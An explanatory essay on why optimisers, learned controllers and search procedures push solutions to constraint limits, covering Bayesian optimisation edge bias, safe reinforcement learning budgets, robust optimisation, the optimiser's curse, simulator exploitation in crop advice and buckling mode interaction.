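Taghavian and colleagues' controller can follow a limit only if sensors measure the limited quantity. It can also overshoot, and any overshoot is a violation because the controller aims for the limit itself. One remedy is to give the controller a slightly lower limit. *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* (2026) used 44.85 °C for a safety limit of 45 °C.

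### Learned controllers that use only extreme actions

Reinforcement learning can produce bang-bang control even when nobody specifies it. Researchers had often noticed that trained programs favoured the largest and smallest actions available. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues tested how much worse those programs would perform if they could use only those extremes.

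An ordinary learned controller chooses each action from a continuous range, for example any force between full reverse and full forward on a joint. The researchers replaced this with a choice between the two extremes. They tried both versions with four learning algorithms, PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite:

- swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, in two versions
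- spinning an object with a finger
- running, with a cheetah and a four-legged robot
- walking, with a dog, a humanoid and a two-legged walker

The restricted controllers generally did about as well as the ordinary ones, though exceptions included SAC on the cart tasks and DreamerV2 on the finger task. The ordinary controllers also tended towards the extremes, most clearly on the finger, walker and four-legged tasks. On the cart, they used extreme forces to swing the pole up and forces near zero to keep it balanced.

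Extreme actions might only have helped the controllers explore while learning. To check this, the researchers trained new controllers to imitate ordinary ones that had already learned their tasks. New controllers limited to extreme actions imitated them well on every task tested except the humanoid, so the ordinary controllers mostly did not depend on intermediate actions.

The maximum principle gives a likely reason. In six of the eight tasks, the score depended only on the state of the simulated body, with no penalty for effort, so H was a straight line in the action. With a penalty proportional to the size of the action, the best pattern becomes full force one way, no force, or full force the other way. A penalty proportional to the square of the action makes H a curve, which can peak anywhere in the range.

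Seyde and colleagues confirmed that penalties for large or abrupt actions made the ordinary controllers gentler and smoother, but only slightly more robust to disturbances. The penalties also lowered the four-legged robot's score on its original objective. When rewards were rare, a penalty could stop the ordinary controllers from learning a task at all, because they reduced the penalty by barely moving and so never found the reward. Controllers limited to extreme actions still solved those tasks because they couldn't choose gentler ones.

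Later work added intermediate actions where they helped. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) starts with a few possible actions and adds finer ones during training. It also warns that bang-bang control can waste energy and wear out real machines, even when it earns the highest reward. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), a simulated spacecraft did best at an inspection task with three actions (full thrust in either direction, or none) and best at docking with a continuous range of thrust.

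*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compared several such methods on eight tasks. The paper's own method, which could use up to nine levels of force, had the highest average score on four. A version of MPO that used only the extreme forces scored highest at making the walker run, by 3.4 per cent. The methods differed in more than the number of force levels, so the scores do not isolate the effect of finer control.

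### When the objective includes battery ageing

For batteries, the equivalent of an effort penalty is a penalty on ageing. Nnorom, Ogut and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization*, consider a battery that earns money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when prices rise. Using the battery more brings in more revenue over hours or days but shortens its life over months or years. Their controller weighs the added revenue against the added ageing.

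This requires a price for ageing. *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (2024) describes a common method, which divides the cost of the battery by the capacity it can lose before replacement. If a $1,000 battery needs replacing after losing 20 per cent of its capacity, a loss of 10 per cent costs $500. According to the paper's title, this is a poor estimate of the revenue lost to ageing. *Extending life of Lithium-ion battery systems by embracing heterogeneities* (2022) instead balances charging speed against degradation with a coefficient from 0 (least degradation) to 1 (fastest charge).

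Whether the ageing penalty changes the pattern depends on how ageing increases with current. Suppose a cell needs 6 amp-hours of charge, the maximum current is 9 A, and no other limit applies. Each hour of charging adds 9 penalty points. If ageing added a fixed number of points per amp-hour, every schedule would have the same ageing penalty, and the maximum current would still be best.

Now suppose that ageing adds penalty points per hour equal to the square of the current in amps. Charging at 9 A takes 40 minutes and adds 6 points for time and 54 for ageing, a total of 60. Charging at 3 A takes two hours and adds 18 points for each, a total of 36. Charging at 1.5 A takes four hours and adds a total of 45. The best current is 3 A for the whole charge, well below the limit.

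It is harder to set a penalty that reflects real ageing. Drummond and colleagues note that penalising high temperatures breaks the assumptions behind their result, because more current then no longer always improves the score. Heat speeds up some of the reactions that age a cell, but it also makes lithium plating less likely, so a penalty on temperature alone could lead the charger to cause more plating.

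The balance also depends on the penalty for charging time. If the penalty were 81 points per hour in the invented example, the best current would be 9 A, which is again the limit.

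## How search procedures reach the edge, by accident and by design

When the fastest charging schedule follows one limit after another, the best solution lies at the limits. Depending on the method, a search can also test settings at a limit even when the best option is far from every limit. This matters most when each trial is a real experiment, because a trial at the highest permitted voltage heats the chip whether or not that setting turns out to be the best.

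### Most of a large box lies near its surface

Many searches start with a range for each decision variable, such as 0.8 to 1.3 V for a voltage. Two ranges form a rectangle and three form a box, and mathematicians also use "box" for more than three. On each face of the box, one variable is at an end of its range.

A value counts here as near an end if it lies in the lowest or highest 5 per cent of its range. With d variables, the share of the box with no variable near an end is 0.9^d, so the share near at least one face is 1 − 0.9^d. That share is 10 per cent for one variable, 19 per cent for two, 65 per cent for 10 and 88 per cent for 20.

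A program that picked settings at random in a 20-variable box would therefore run 88 per cent of its trials near a face. On average, only two of the 20 variables would be near an end of their range, but one can be enough to make a trial unsafe if it is the voltage.

### Why Bayesian optimisation tries the edges

Bayesian optimisation often visits the edges more than their share of the volume would explain. It works as follows:

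1. Run a few initial trials, often at random settings.
2. Fit a *surrogate model* to the results. This is usually a *Gaussian process*, which gives each untested setting a predicted score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, that measures how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose the next setting with an *acquisition rule*. If low scores are good, a common rule picks the setting with the lowest μ − λσ, where a larger λ makes the search favour uncertain settings more.
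4. Run that trial, add the result and return to step 2.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so each trial reduces uncertainty about nearby settings. A setting in the middle of the box can have trials on every side, but half the region around a setting on a face lies outside the box, where the search can't run trials. At a corner of a three-variable box, seven-eighths of the surrounding region lies outside.

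Suppose that a standard Gaussian process starts with a σ of 1 for untested settings and a correlation of 0.8 between the scores of two settings 0.1 apart. A setting at the end of a range, 0.1 from its only neighbouring trial, then has a σ of 0.6, while one halfway between two trials, 0.1 from each, has a σ of only about 0.3. If both have the same predicted score, the acquisition rule picks the one at the end.

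Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) point out in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* that σ depends on where the trials were and not on their results, as long as the model's own parameters stay fixed. The pull towards the edges therefore exists before the search has learned anything about the objective. They measured this pull on a function of two variables, using 10,000 sets of initial trials of each size. A rule that picked the most uncertain setting always chose one within 5 per cent of an edge. A rule that also counted the predicted score did so 48 per cent of the time after five initial trials, 40 per cent after 10 and 15 per cent after 25. A random choice on their grid would do so about 16 per cent of the time, so by 25 trials the results had offset the pull.

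To test their explanation, the researchers changed the surrogate to include mirror images of each trial beyond the faces of the box. With the most-uncertain rule, this removed 7 per cent of the excess edge trials for two variables and 28 per cent for six. The reduction fits the explanation, but most of the excess remained, perhaps because mirror images add no new information. Other acquisition rules avoid the outermost settings. A rule that picks the trial that should most reduce uncertainty across the whole box usually chooses a setting some way inside, because a trial at the edge reveals less about the rest of the box.

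Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) proved in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that, with a linear surrogate, any acquisition rule that favours higher predictions and higher uncertainty always picks a point with at least one variable at the end of its range. A corner would be a best solution if the true objective were also linear, but it may peak in the middle. The researchers removed the problem by mapping the box-shaped search space onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre. Linear models then matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to about 6,000 variables.

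### What unnecessary edge trials cost

Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, separated the effect of the best point's location from the effect of the search method. Their three-variable test function had four dips of the same shape: one near a corner, one near an edge, one near a face and one in the interior. They made one dip deeper than the others and varied which one. The corner regions made up 2.5 per cent of the search space but received 60 per cent of the first five trials after the initial set, while the interior made up 35 per cent and received 2 per cent. This pattern hardly changed when the deepest dip moved.

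The standard method reached the deepest dip in 83 per cent of runs when it was near a corner, but in 19 per cent when it was in the interior. Three other versions, which multiplied σ by a weight to offset the pull towards the edges, reached the corner dip in 17 to 33 per cent of runs and the interior one in 50 to 69 per cent.

In a simulated task where a robot pushes an object, one variable was an angle, so the two ends of its range described the same physical position. The standard method still spent many trials at the ends of the variables' ranges.

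*How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (Cheon, Odgers and colleagues, July 2026) measured how many trials a search takes to find the best point of a function. The researchers generated the function on a grid of 1,331 points and gave the surrogate the exact statistical rule behind it, so that a badly fitted model could not explain the result. They ran 100,000 searches for each number of random initial trials from 1 to 35, and included those initial trials in the count.

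A search needed about 94 trials in total when it started with one initial trial, about 76 with 16, and about 81 with 35. The researchers traced three searches that started with a single trial, and all three went first to distant corners, although the best point was well inside the grid. Running more random trials at the start reduces the uncertainty at the corners, but running too many wastes trials.

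The acquisition rule in these searches was *expected improvement*, which picks the setting that should beat the best result so far by the most on average. Looking two trials ahead instead of one reduced the lowest total to about 73, with 11 initial trials. Another rule, *Thompson sampling*, draws a random function that fits the results so far and tries that function's best point. In the researchers' other tests, its performance hardly depended on the number of initial trials but was worse overall.

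Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), however, proved in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* that expected improvement stays close to the best result so far under two conditions. The model must treat existing results as almost unrelated to one another, which often happens with many variables, and the best result must be better than the model's average. A search that starts from one poor result fails the second condition, so the proof does not rule out the corner visits that Cheon and colleagues saw. Hvarfner and colleagues add that edge trials can still occur if the model treats a variable as unimportant, because it then predicts nearly the same score at the ends of that variable's range as in the middle.

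*Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes an early correction. If the next proposed setting is within 1 per cent of a face, the program skips the trial, adds an artificial observation that the score gets worse towards that face, refits the model and chooses again. On 100 random three-variable functions with noisy results, this did at least as well as the standard method. It did slightly worse when the best point was exactly on a face. The correction assumes that the best setting is not at an edge, which the designer of the hydraulic cylinder or the processor could not assume.

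Noisy results make the problem worse because the search takes longer to learn which settings are good. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) tested how well standard methods find the best brain-stimulation settings for simulated patients. When the effect of stimulation was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, the methods could not find the best settings consistently, mainly because they ran too many trials at the edges. With a real patient, one of those edges could be the strongest stimulation the doctor permits.

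### Solvers that stop just past a limit

Numerical solvers can approach a limit from the forbidden side. The penalties described earlier usually leave a small excess, which the *augmented Lagrangian method* reduces in stages. COMSOL's *About Constraint Handling*, part of the documentation for an engineering simulation program, describes the steps:

1. Set the multiplier of each limit to zero, add a penalty for violations and solve the problem. The solution generally breaks the limits.
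2. Adjust the multipliers and penalties according to the size of the violations.
3. Solve again, and repeat until every violation is within a set tolerance.

Suppose the limit is 95 °C, an extra degree there adds one point of speed, and this gain falls by a quarter of a point with each further degree. The penalty is again (μ/2)(T − 95)², with μ fixed at 0.25. The first solution is 97 °C, where the speed gained from a slight further rise in temperature equals the added penalty. The solver then raises the multiplier by μ times the excess, from 0 to 0.5, which adds a penalty of half a point for every degree above the limit. The next solution is 96 °C, followed by 95.5, 95.25, 95.13 and 95.06 °C. With a tolerance of 0.1 °C, the solver stops at 95.06 °C and reports that the solution meets the limit. The multiplier is by then close to 1, the shadow price of the limit in points per degree.

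An excess of 0.06 °C is smaller than most sensor errors. But every solution in the sequence is above the limit, so a looser tolerance means a hotter chip. The percentage tolerance in Altair's HyperStudy is generally a percentage of the limit's value, so the choice of unit can change how much excess it allows. One per cent of 95 °C is just under 1 degree, but the same limit in kelvin is about 368 K, and 1 per cent of that is 3.7 degrees.

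Other solvers in COMSOL's program behave differently. COBYLA, which replaces the objective and limits with simple approximations, can return an answer slightly outside the limits, especially if the limits are curved. EGO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that models both the objective and the limits, can also return an answer slightly outside them. One version of MMA keeps the result of every main step within the limits. Two engineers with the same model and limit can therefore get answers on opposite sides of that limit if they use different solvers.

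### Searching the edge on purpose

If the best solution probably lies on a limit, searching there first saves effort. *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility* (Schoenauer and Michalewicz, 1996) describes an evolutionary algorithm that searches only on the limit. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and make new ones by combining two candidates or changing one at random.

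In one test, the product of 20 variables had to be at least 0.75. Every initial candidate had a product of exactly 0.75, and the researchers designed each operation to keep it there. A random change multiplied one variable by some factor and divided another by the same amount. To combine two candidates, the algorithm took a weighted geometric mean of each variable. With two variables, for example, combining (3, 0.25) and (1, 0.75) with equal weights gives about (1.73, 0.43), and the product is still 0.75.

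Every run reached a score of 0.80, against about 0.76 for an earlier algorithm that used penalties. The earlier algorithm had 20,000 evaluations, while the new one ran for up to 4,000 generations of 30 candidates, so a longer search may explain part of the gain. The method needs a simple formula for the limit, and it can never find a better solution that lies inside the limit.

Schoenauer and Michalewicz also describe *strategic oscillation*, a method associated with Fred Glover. The search crosses the limit repeatedly in both directions, so it can return to the limit at a different place.

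Often nobody has a formula for the limit. A new material may fail to form, or a part may break before anyone can measure its performance. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, trained a group of neural networks to estimate the probability that a design will work. Their search picks the most promising design whose estimated probability is at least 0.5 − σ, where σ measures how much the networks' estimates differ. If σ is 0.2, the search may try a design with only an estimated 30 per cent chance of working. As the estimates converge, the threshold rises towards 50 per cent.

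The researchers compared this method with four others on three artificial functions and nine engineering problems, including a pressure vessel, a welded beam and a gearbox. It was among the best on nearly all of them, though another method did slightly better on a beam problem with 30 variables. Unlike the 1996 algorithm, it can also search the interior, and it still performed well when they moved the best points of the artificial functions away from the limits.

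All nine engineering problems had their best known solution on a limit. This supports the argument that physical limits often determine the best design, although nine standard problems are a small sample. Tian and colleagues note that when people choose the limits, the best solution may lie inside them.

Failed designs did no damage in these tests because the failures were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that they ignored harms such as a motor damaged by too much voltage. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* instead prioritises avoiding such failures, even if it then finds a worse solution.

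### Training a program to use its whole safety budget

Reinforcement learning can represent a limit with a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each action changes the state and produces a reward and a cost, which might count collisions. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J_r, among those whose expected total cost, J_c, is at most a budget d. Both totals give less weight to later steps.

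Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every best policy within the budget uses all of it, so that J_c = d, under these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The search covers every *stationary* policy, meaning one whose rule does not change over time.
- At least one policy meets the budget.
- Every policy that would earn the highest reward without a budget exceeds it.

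The proof mixes policies. Suppose the budget is 25, policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 15, and policy B earns the highest possible reward, 20, at a cost of 65. Using A in four runs out of five and B in the fifth gives an average reward of 12 and an average cost of exactly 25, which meets a limit on the average even though one run in five costs 65. Some stationary policy achieves the same averages, so A was not the best. The same argument works for any policy with unused budget.

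Fan and colleagues' training method aims for the budget directly. Let g_r and g_c be the directions in which small changes to the policy increase reward and cost fastest, and let δ = J_c − d. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each update moves the policy in the direction

[g_r − (g_r·g_c / |g_c|²) g_c] − η δ g_c / |g_c|

The part in square brackets increases the reward without changing the cost, at least for small steps. The second part moves the cost towards the budget, and η sets how strongly. δ is positive when the policy is over budget, so the update lowers the cost, and negative when it is under budget, so the update raises the cost.

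The researchers tested the method on a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. It earned more reward than two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while theirs stayed well below it. The result covers one task, and the researchers do not claim that the ranking holds on others. Their convergence proofs also assume exact values for the gradients and the cost, whereas the test used estimates.

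Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as waste because using it can often increase reward. If g_r and g_c point in broadly similar directions, a small increase in cost allows a higher reward, just as a higher temperature limit allowed the processor to run faster. A policy that stays below the budget then gets less reward than the rules allow.

But the second part of the update raises the cost of any policy under budget, whether or not the reward rises. Suppose the highest-reward policy has a cost of only 15 against a budget of 25, which breaks the theorem's last assumption. The update would still push the cost towards 25, although no extra reward is available. The researchers' main measure of success, the distance between the cost and the budget, has a similar weakness because it gives a policy 5 units over budget the same score as one 5 units under.

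Using the whole budget makes sense when extra cost increases reward, the program can measure the cost accurately, and the budget already includes a safety margin. A delivery robot's energy allowance could meet these conditions if the robot had a separate reserve for getting home. If the cost counts collisions, a policy with 15 is safer than one with 25, but the problem as written doesn't reward the difference. A designer who wants fewer collisions than the limit allows has to penalise collisions in the objective, as with heat and battery ageing.

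## Why small errors matter most at a limit

A processor running exactly at its 95 °C limit has no margin for error, and neither does a learned policy that uses its whole safety budget. Designers find such solutions with models and measurements, which are never exact. An error that would be harmless in the middle of the feasible set can push a solution at the limit over it.

### How often a design on a limit exceeds it

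Suppose a model predicts a chip's temperature, and the real temperature is equally likely to be above or below the prediction. If the limit is 95 °C and the optimiser picks a setting predicted to reach exactly that temperature, the chip exceeds the limit half the time. If a more accurate model cuts the typical error from 2 °C to 0.2 °C, the chip exceeds the limit by less, but just as often.

"Half the time" can mean two things. If the error comes from differences between chips, half the chips always run too hot. If it comes from changes in the weather, every chip runs too hot on half the days.

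A design is less likely to meet all its limits when more of them are active. The hydraulic cylinder described earlier is at its limits on force, wall thickness and pressure. If each had an independent, symmetric error, only one cylinder in eight would meet all three limits (½ × ½ × ½). This figure changes if the errors share a cause. If only the pressure varied, a rise would break the pressure limit and a fall would leave too little force, so any variation would break one of the two limits.

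A little headroom makes crossing the limit much less likely. The table gives headroom in standard deviations of the error, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Headroom on each limit | Chance of exceeding one limit | Chance that three independent limits all hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 60% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 93% |
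| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 99.6% |

*Reliability-based design* uses this relationship. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability of breaking a limit, such as 1 per cent, and the optimiser searches only among designs that meet it. For a limit with random coefficients, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) turn this requirement into an ordinary constraint in *Robust optimization* by requiring the predicted value plus Ω standard deviations to be within the limit. With normally distributed errors, an Ω of 5.24 keeps the probability of breaking the limit below one in a million. They warn that the method needs strong evidence that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

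The best design will usually use the whole permitted probability, just as it would use any other headroom, but the designer has moved the limit to where an error does less harm.

### The NETLIB study

NETLIB is a public library of linear programmes, many of them from real planning problems, that researchers use to test solvers. In 2000, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, checked how well the "optimal" solutions to 90 of these problems survived small errors in the data:

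1. They solved each problem as written.
2. They decided which coefficients were uncertain. They treated simple fractions, and everything in an equality constraint, as exact. A coefficient such as 8.598819 was probably a measurement or forecast, so they treated it as uncertain.
3. They changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 per cent and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints.

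In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution missed at least one constraint by more than half of the required value. The largest miss, in a problem called PILOT4, was 2,100 times the required value.

*Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, describes a constraint in PILOT4 that requires a sum to be at least 23.387. The solver's solution meets it exactly. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent in the coefficients, the solution broke the constraint half the time, as the symmetry argument predicts. In 18 per cent of cases, the sum fell short by more than one and a half times the required value.

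Such small errors do so much damage because 23.387, the value in the published solution, is the difference between two much larger amounts, about 104,958 and about 104,935. An error of 0.1 per cent in either amount is about 105, or 4.5 times what the constraint requires.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then looked for *robust* solutions, which must meet every constraint for all coefficient values within a stated range. With a range of 0.1 per cent, the robust solution was less than 1 per cent worse than the original in every problem.

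A robust solution can differ in kind from the original. Delage's *A short introduction to robust optimization* gives the example of a drug company whose most profitable plan uses every gram of an ingredient extracted from a raw material. If the material yields 2 per cent less than expected, profit falls by 22 per cent. Under the robust plan, the company buys a different material with a more predictable yield, and is guaranteed a profit only 6 per cent below the original forecast.

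Protection against errors can also worsen a design's performance by much more than 1 per cent. In their 2002 article, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing how strongly to weight the signal from each. The signal had to be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible in most others. The standard solution reduced the unwanted signal to 0.018, but errors of up to 0.1 per cent in the weights raised it to between 97 and 536. A robust design had an unwanted signal of about 0.065 with or without those errors. That is more than three times the standard solution's error-free level, but nobody could have built the rings accurately enough to reach that level.

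### The optimiser's curse

So far, each error has been as likely to help as to hurt. A search changes this because it favours options whose errors make them look better than they are.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

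This disappointment comes from picking the highest estimate, which favours options whose estimates are too high. If the analyst picked one of the three at random, its estimate would be too high as often as too low, and the errors would average out over many decisions. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because luck plays little part in the choice when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some of their original figures.

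At a limit, the same selection makes violations more frequent. Suppose three chip layouts all run at 95 °C at the same speed, and the model's prediction for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The designer picks the layout with the lowest prediction, which is 93.3 °C on average. An optimiser then uses the apparent headroom to raise the speed until the predicted temperature reaches 95 °C. If the prediction error stays the same, the real temperature now averages 96.7 °C. The chip exceeds its 95 °C limit seven times in eight, because it stays below the limit only if all three predictions were too high. With 10 layouts, it would almost always exceed the limit, by an average of about 3 °C.

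Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and more strongly when the estimates are noisier. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the average.

Another remedy is to retest the winner with fresh noise. An AI agent did this in one of Reed and colleagues' projects, which compared designs for a neural network that reconstructs electric currents from magnetic images. A network's score depends partly on the random numbers that start its training. The agent measured how much the score varied between random starts, promoted a design only if its improvement was clearly larger than that variation, and confirmed winners with several starts.

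### How a search exploits a simulator

Repeating a test can show that a good score was due to chance, but it doesn't reveal an error that the simulator produces every time. A search can keep moving towards such an error as long as the score improves.

*Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises farmers each week on irrigation and fertiliser. A language model sets bounds on sensible amounts, based on the soil, the crop's growth stage and the weather. An optimiser then searches within those bounds, using a crop simulator called APSIM to predict the season's profit, minus penalties for environmental damage such as nitrogen washing out of the soil.

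The weather for the rest of the season is unknown, so the optimiser uses a simulated seven-day forecast, followed by the weather from a similar past year. At the end of each season, the researchers ran the advice through APSIM again with the actual weather.

The researchers tested whether the bounds mattered by first replacing them with looser ones that stayed the same every week, and then removing the upper limits. The table shows averages for maize in an irrigated region of South Asia over 11 seasons, from 2015 to 2025.

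| Bounds | Yield (kg per hectare) | Profit ($ per hectare) | Production cost ($ per hectare) | Environmental penalty ($ per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the language model | 7,461 | 7,025 | 470 | 267 |
| Loose and fixed | 7,615 | 7,200 | 401 | 321 |
| No upper limits | 7,083 | 1,683 | 4,451 | 1,234 |

With loose bounds, profit rose by 2.5 per cent and the environmental penalty rose by 20 per cent. Some of the recommended doses were impractical. In one week of 2024, the optimiser recommended 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which is too little for a farmer to apply. In 2019, it recommended 190 kg in a single dose at planting, before the young crop could take it up. Neither APSIM nor the profit formula accounts for whether a dose suits the crop's growth stage or the farmer's equipment, so the optimiser could recommend doses like these.

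Without upper limits, average profit fell by 76 per cent, and four of the 11 seasons made a loss. In 2019, the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about 6,000 mm of water in the first week. The predicted profit was about $6,421 per hectare. With the actual weather, 3,271 kg of nitrate per hectare washed out of the soil, and the season lost $2,887 per hectare.

Charan and colleagues conclude that the bounds prevent the optimiser from exploiting the simulator. The loose-bounds result supports this well, because the score improved while the advice became less practical. The 2019 loss is a different kind of failure. APSIM produced both the predicted profit and the loss, and the main difference was the weather. The optimiser had therefore chosen a plan that depended on one guess about the season. It also had to search an unlimited range in a limited number of trials, so it may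 have missed better plans. All these outcomes are simulated, so they don't show what the advice would do in a real field.

### Structures that can buckle in two ways

An optimised structure can also depend on conditions that its designer never meant to assume. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe a framework of bars, fixed at one end, that a solver made as stiff as possible under one load. Under a stray load 1 per cent as large, the framework's compliance, a measure of how much it gives way, was 17 times as high as under the main load. A version that also allowed for stray loads was only 0.2 per cent less stiff under the main load.

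A thin-walled column under compression can buckle in two ways. The whole column can bow sideways, or its walls can wrinkle locally. Suppose a designer can change the width of a square tube but not its length or weight. Doubling the width halves the thickness of the walls. The load at which the whole column bows becomes four times as high, but the load at which the walls wrinkle falls to a sixteenth. The column is only as strong as the lower of these two loads, so its calculated strength is highest at the width where they are equal. An optimiser therefore chooses that width, so the column would buckle in both ways at the same load.

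These two forms of buckling, or *modes*, can reinforce each other. *Mode Interaction in Structures* describes a column that van der Neut studied, in which neither mode was dangerous alone. The column could still carry the same load after it began to bow, and its walls could carry more after they wrinkled. But together the modes made the column sensitive to small imperfections when the two buckling loads were in certain proportions. Thompson and Hunt later developed a theory of what happens when the modes coincide.

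The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had worked out how imperfections reduce the strength of a sensitive structure. Let P_c be the buckling load of a perfect structure and P_s the load at which the real one collapses. Let δ be the size of the imperfection, t the wall thickness, and b a number that is more negative for more sensitive structures. For a single, symmetric mode, Koiter's law is

(1 − P_s/P_c)^1.5 = 2.6 × √(−b) × (δ/t) × (P_s/P_c)

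If b is −1 and the imperfection is a tenth of the wall thickness, the structure collapses at about 68 per cent of its perfect strength. An imperfection of a hundredth of the thickness reduces the strength by 8 per cent. For small imperfections, the lost strength grows roughly as δ to the power of two-thirds, so the smallest imperfections cause the greatest loss relative to their size. Interacting modes need a longer calculation, but they can cause a similarly steep loss.

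Some shapes are sensitive to small errors even if nobody has optimised them. *imperfection sensitivity from Koiter asymptotic theory* gives thin spheres under outside pressure and thin cylinders under end-to-end compression as extreme examples. *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the strength of wind-turbine tower tubes varies widely because they have many nearly coincident buckling modes and unavoidable manufacturing defects. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40 per cent of the theoretical load for a perfect dome.

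An optimiser that calculates only the strength of a perfect structure cannot account for the strength lost to imperfections. The width at which the buckling loads are equal may still be the best, but the designer has to include realistic imperfections when comparing the candidate widths to find out.

### The highest-scoring pulse sequence

A solution can be just as fragile when it is not at an explicit limit. In another of Reed and colleagues' projects, an AI agent designed pulse sequences for sensors that use electron spins in a solid. Neighbouring spins disturb one another, and a good sequence cancels most of the disturbance.

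The scoring program simulated three spins in a row and calculated how closely each sequence returned them to their starting state. The simulation included a consistent error in the pulses but no random noise, so no sequence could score highest by luck. The agent had to beat yxx48, a published sequence that earlier researchers had found with reinforcement learning.

The campaign scored about 10 million sequences in 16 hours. The winner, W_rev, left an error 753 times smaller than yxx48's. Another sequence, B1, scored lower, with an error about 30 times smaller than the benchmark's.

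The researchers then tested a condition the scoring program had left out. In a real material, the local magnetic field differs from spin to spin, so they gave each spin its own random frequency offset and averaged the results of 500 simulations. W_rev did worse than yxx48 when the offsets ranged up to only a quarter of the coupling strength between neighbouring spins. B1 stayed ahead at every level tested, and its error was 15 to 27 times smaller than the benchmark's even when the offsets ranged up to twice the coupling strength.

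There had already been a warning in earlier tests, when the agent tried the leading sequences under 23 other conditions, changing the timing, frequency and pulses. B1 beat yxx48 in all 23, while W_rev beat B1 in only two. Yet W_rev kept its lead on the main score when the researchers simulated chains of up to 12 spins, so robustness to one change did not guarantee robustness to another. The results are from simulations, and the researchers are planning a laboratory test.

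### Limits on average cost

In reinforcement learning, a limit on average cost allows individual runs to exceed it even if the model has no errors. In the earlier policy mixture, for example, one run in five had a cost of 65 against a budget of 25. If costs are instead spread symmetrically around their average, a policy that uses the whole budget exceeds it in about half its runs, for the same reason that a chip with a predicted temperature of 95 °C exceeds its limit about half the time.

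A limit on a high *quantile* is stricter. For example, requiring at least 90 per cent of runs to have a cost of 25 or less would rule out that mixture. But training produces few examples of the worst runs, so estimates of how bad they can be are unreliable.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values:

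1. Run the current policy and record the costs.
2. Take the costs above the average and fit a *generalised Pareto distribution*, a curve that often describes the values above a high threshold well.
3. Use the curve to estimate how far a rare, expensive run would exceed the average.
4. Update the policy so that the average plus this excess stays within the limit.

If rare runs exceed the average by 13, for example, the average must be no higher than 12 to meet a limit of 25. The method also replays extreme examples more often during training, so that the policy learns more from them.

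The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25. They report that it stayed within the cost limit throughout training when the starting policy was already within it, and that in the other tasks it soon came within the limit and stayed there. Its rewards were similar to those of CPO, an older method that limits the expected cost. In one navigation task, CPO earned higher rewards but exceeded the limit.

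Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violations, but their training graphs plot average costs, which could hide individual runs above 25. They prove that, under the theory's assumptions, their method is less likely to violate the constraint than methods that limit only the expected cost. In the main experiments, they fitted the curve to only 20 samples. They acknowledge that the curve can fit poorly when extreme costs are barely higher than ordinary ones. It also cannot account for a kind of accident that never happened in training.

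### When it is safe to approach a limit

Approaching a limit can be safe if the limit is well measured and the errors are small compared with the safety margin. The half-the-time result measures how often a design exceeds its limit, not how much harm that does. If the error in a chip's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and damage begins 20 °C above the limit, the chip may often exceed the limit without being harmed.

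Many solutions on a limit are also less sensitive than PILOT4's. In a table from the NETLIB study, reproduced by Delage, only 27 of the 90 problems had solutions with a significant chance of violating a constraint by more than 5 per cent, even with data errors of up to 1 per cent.

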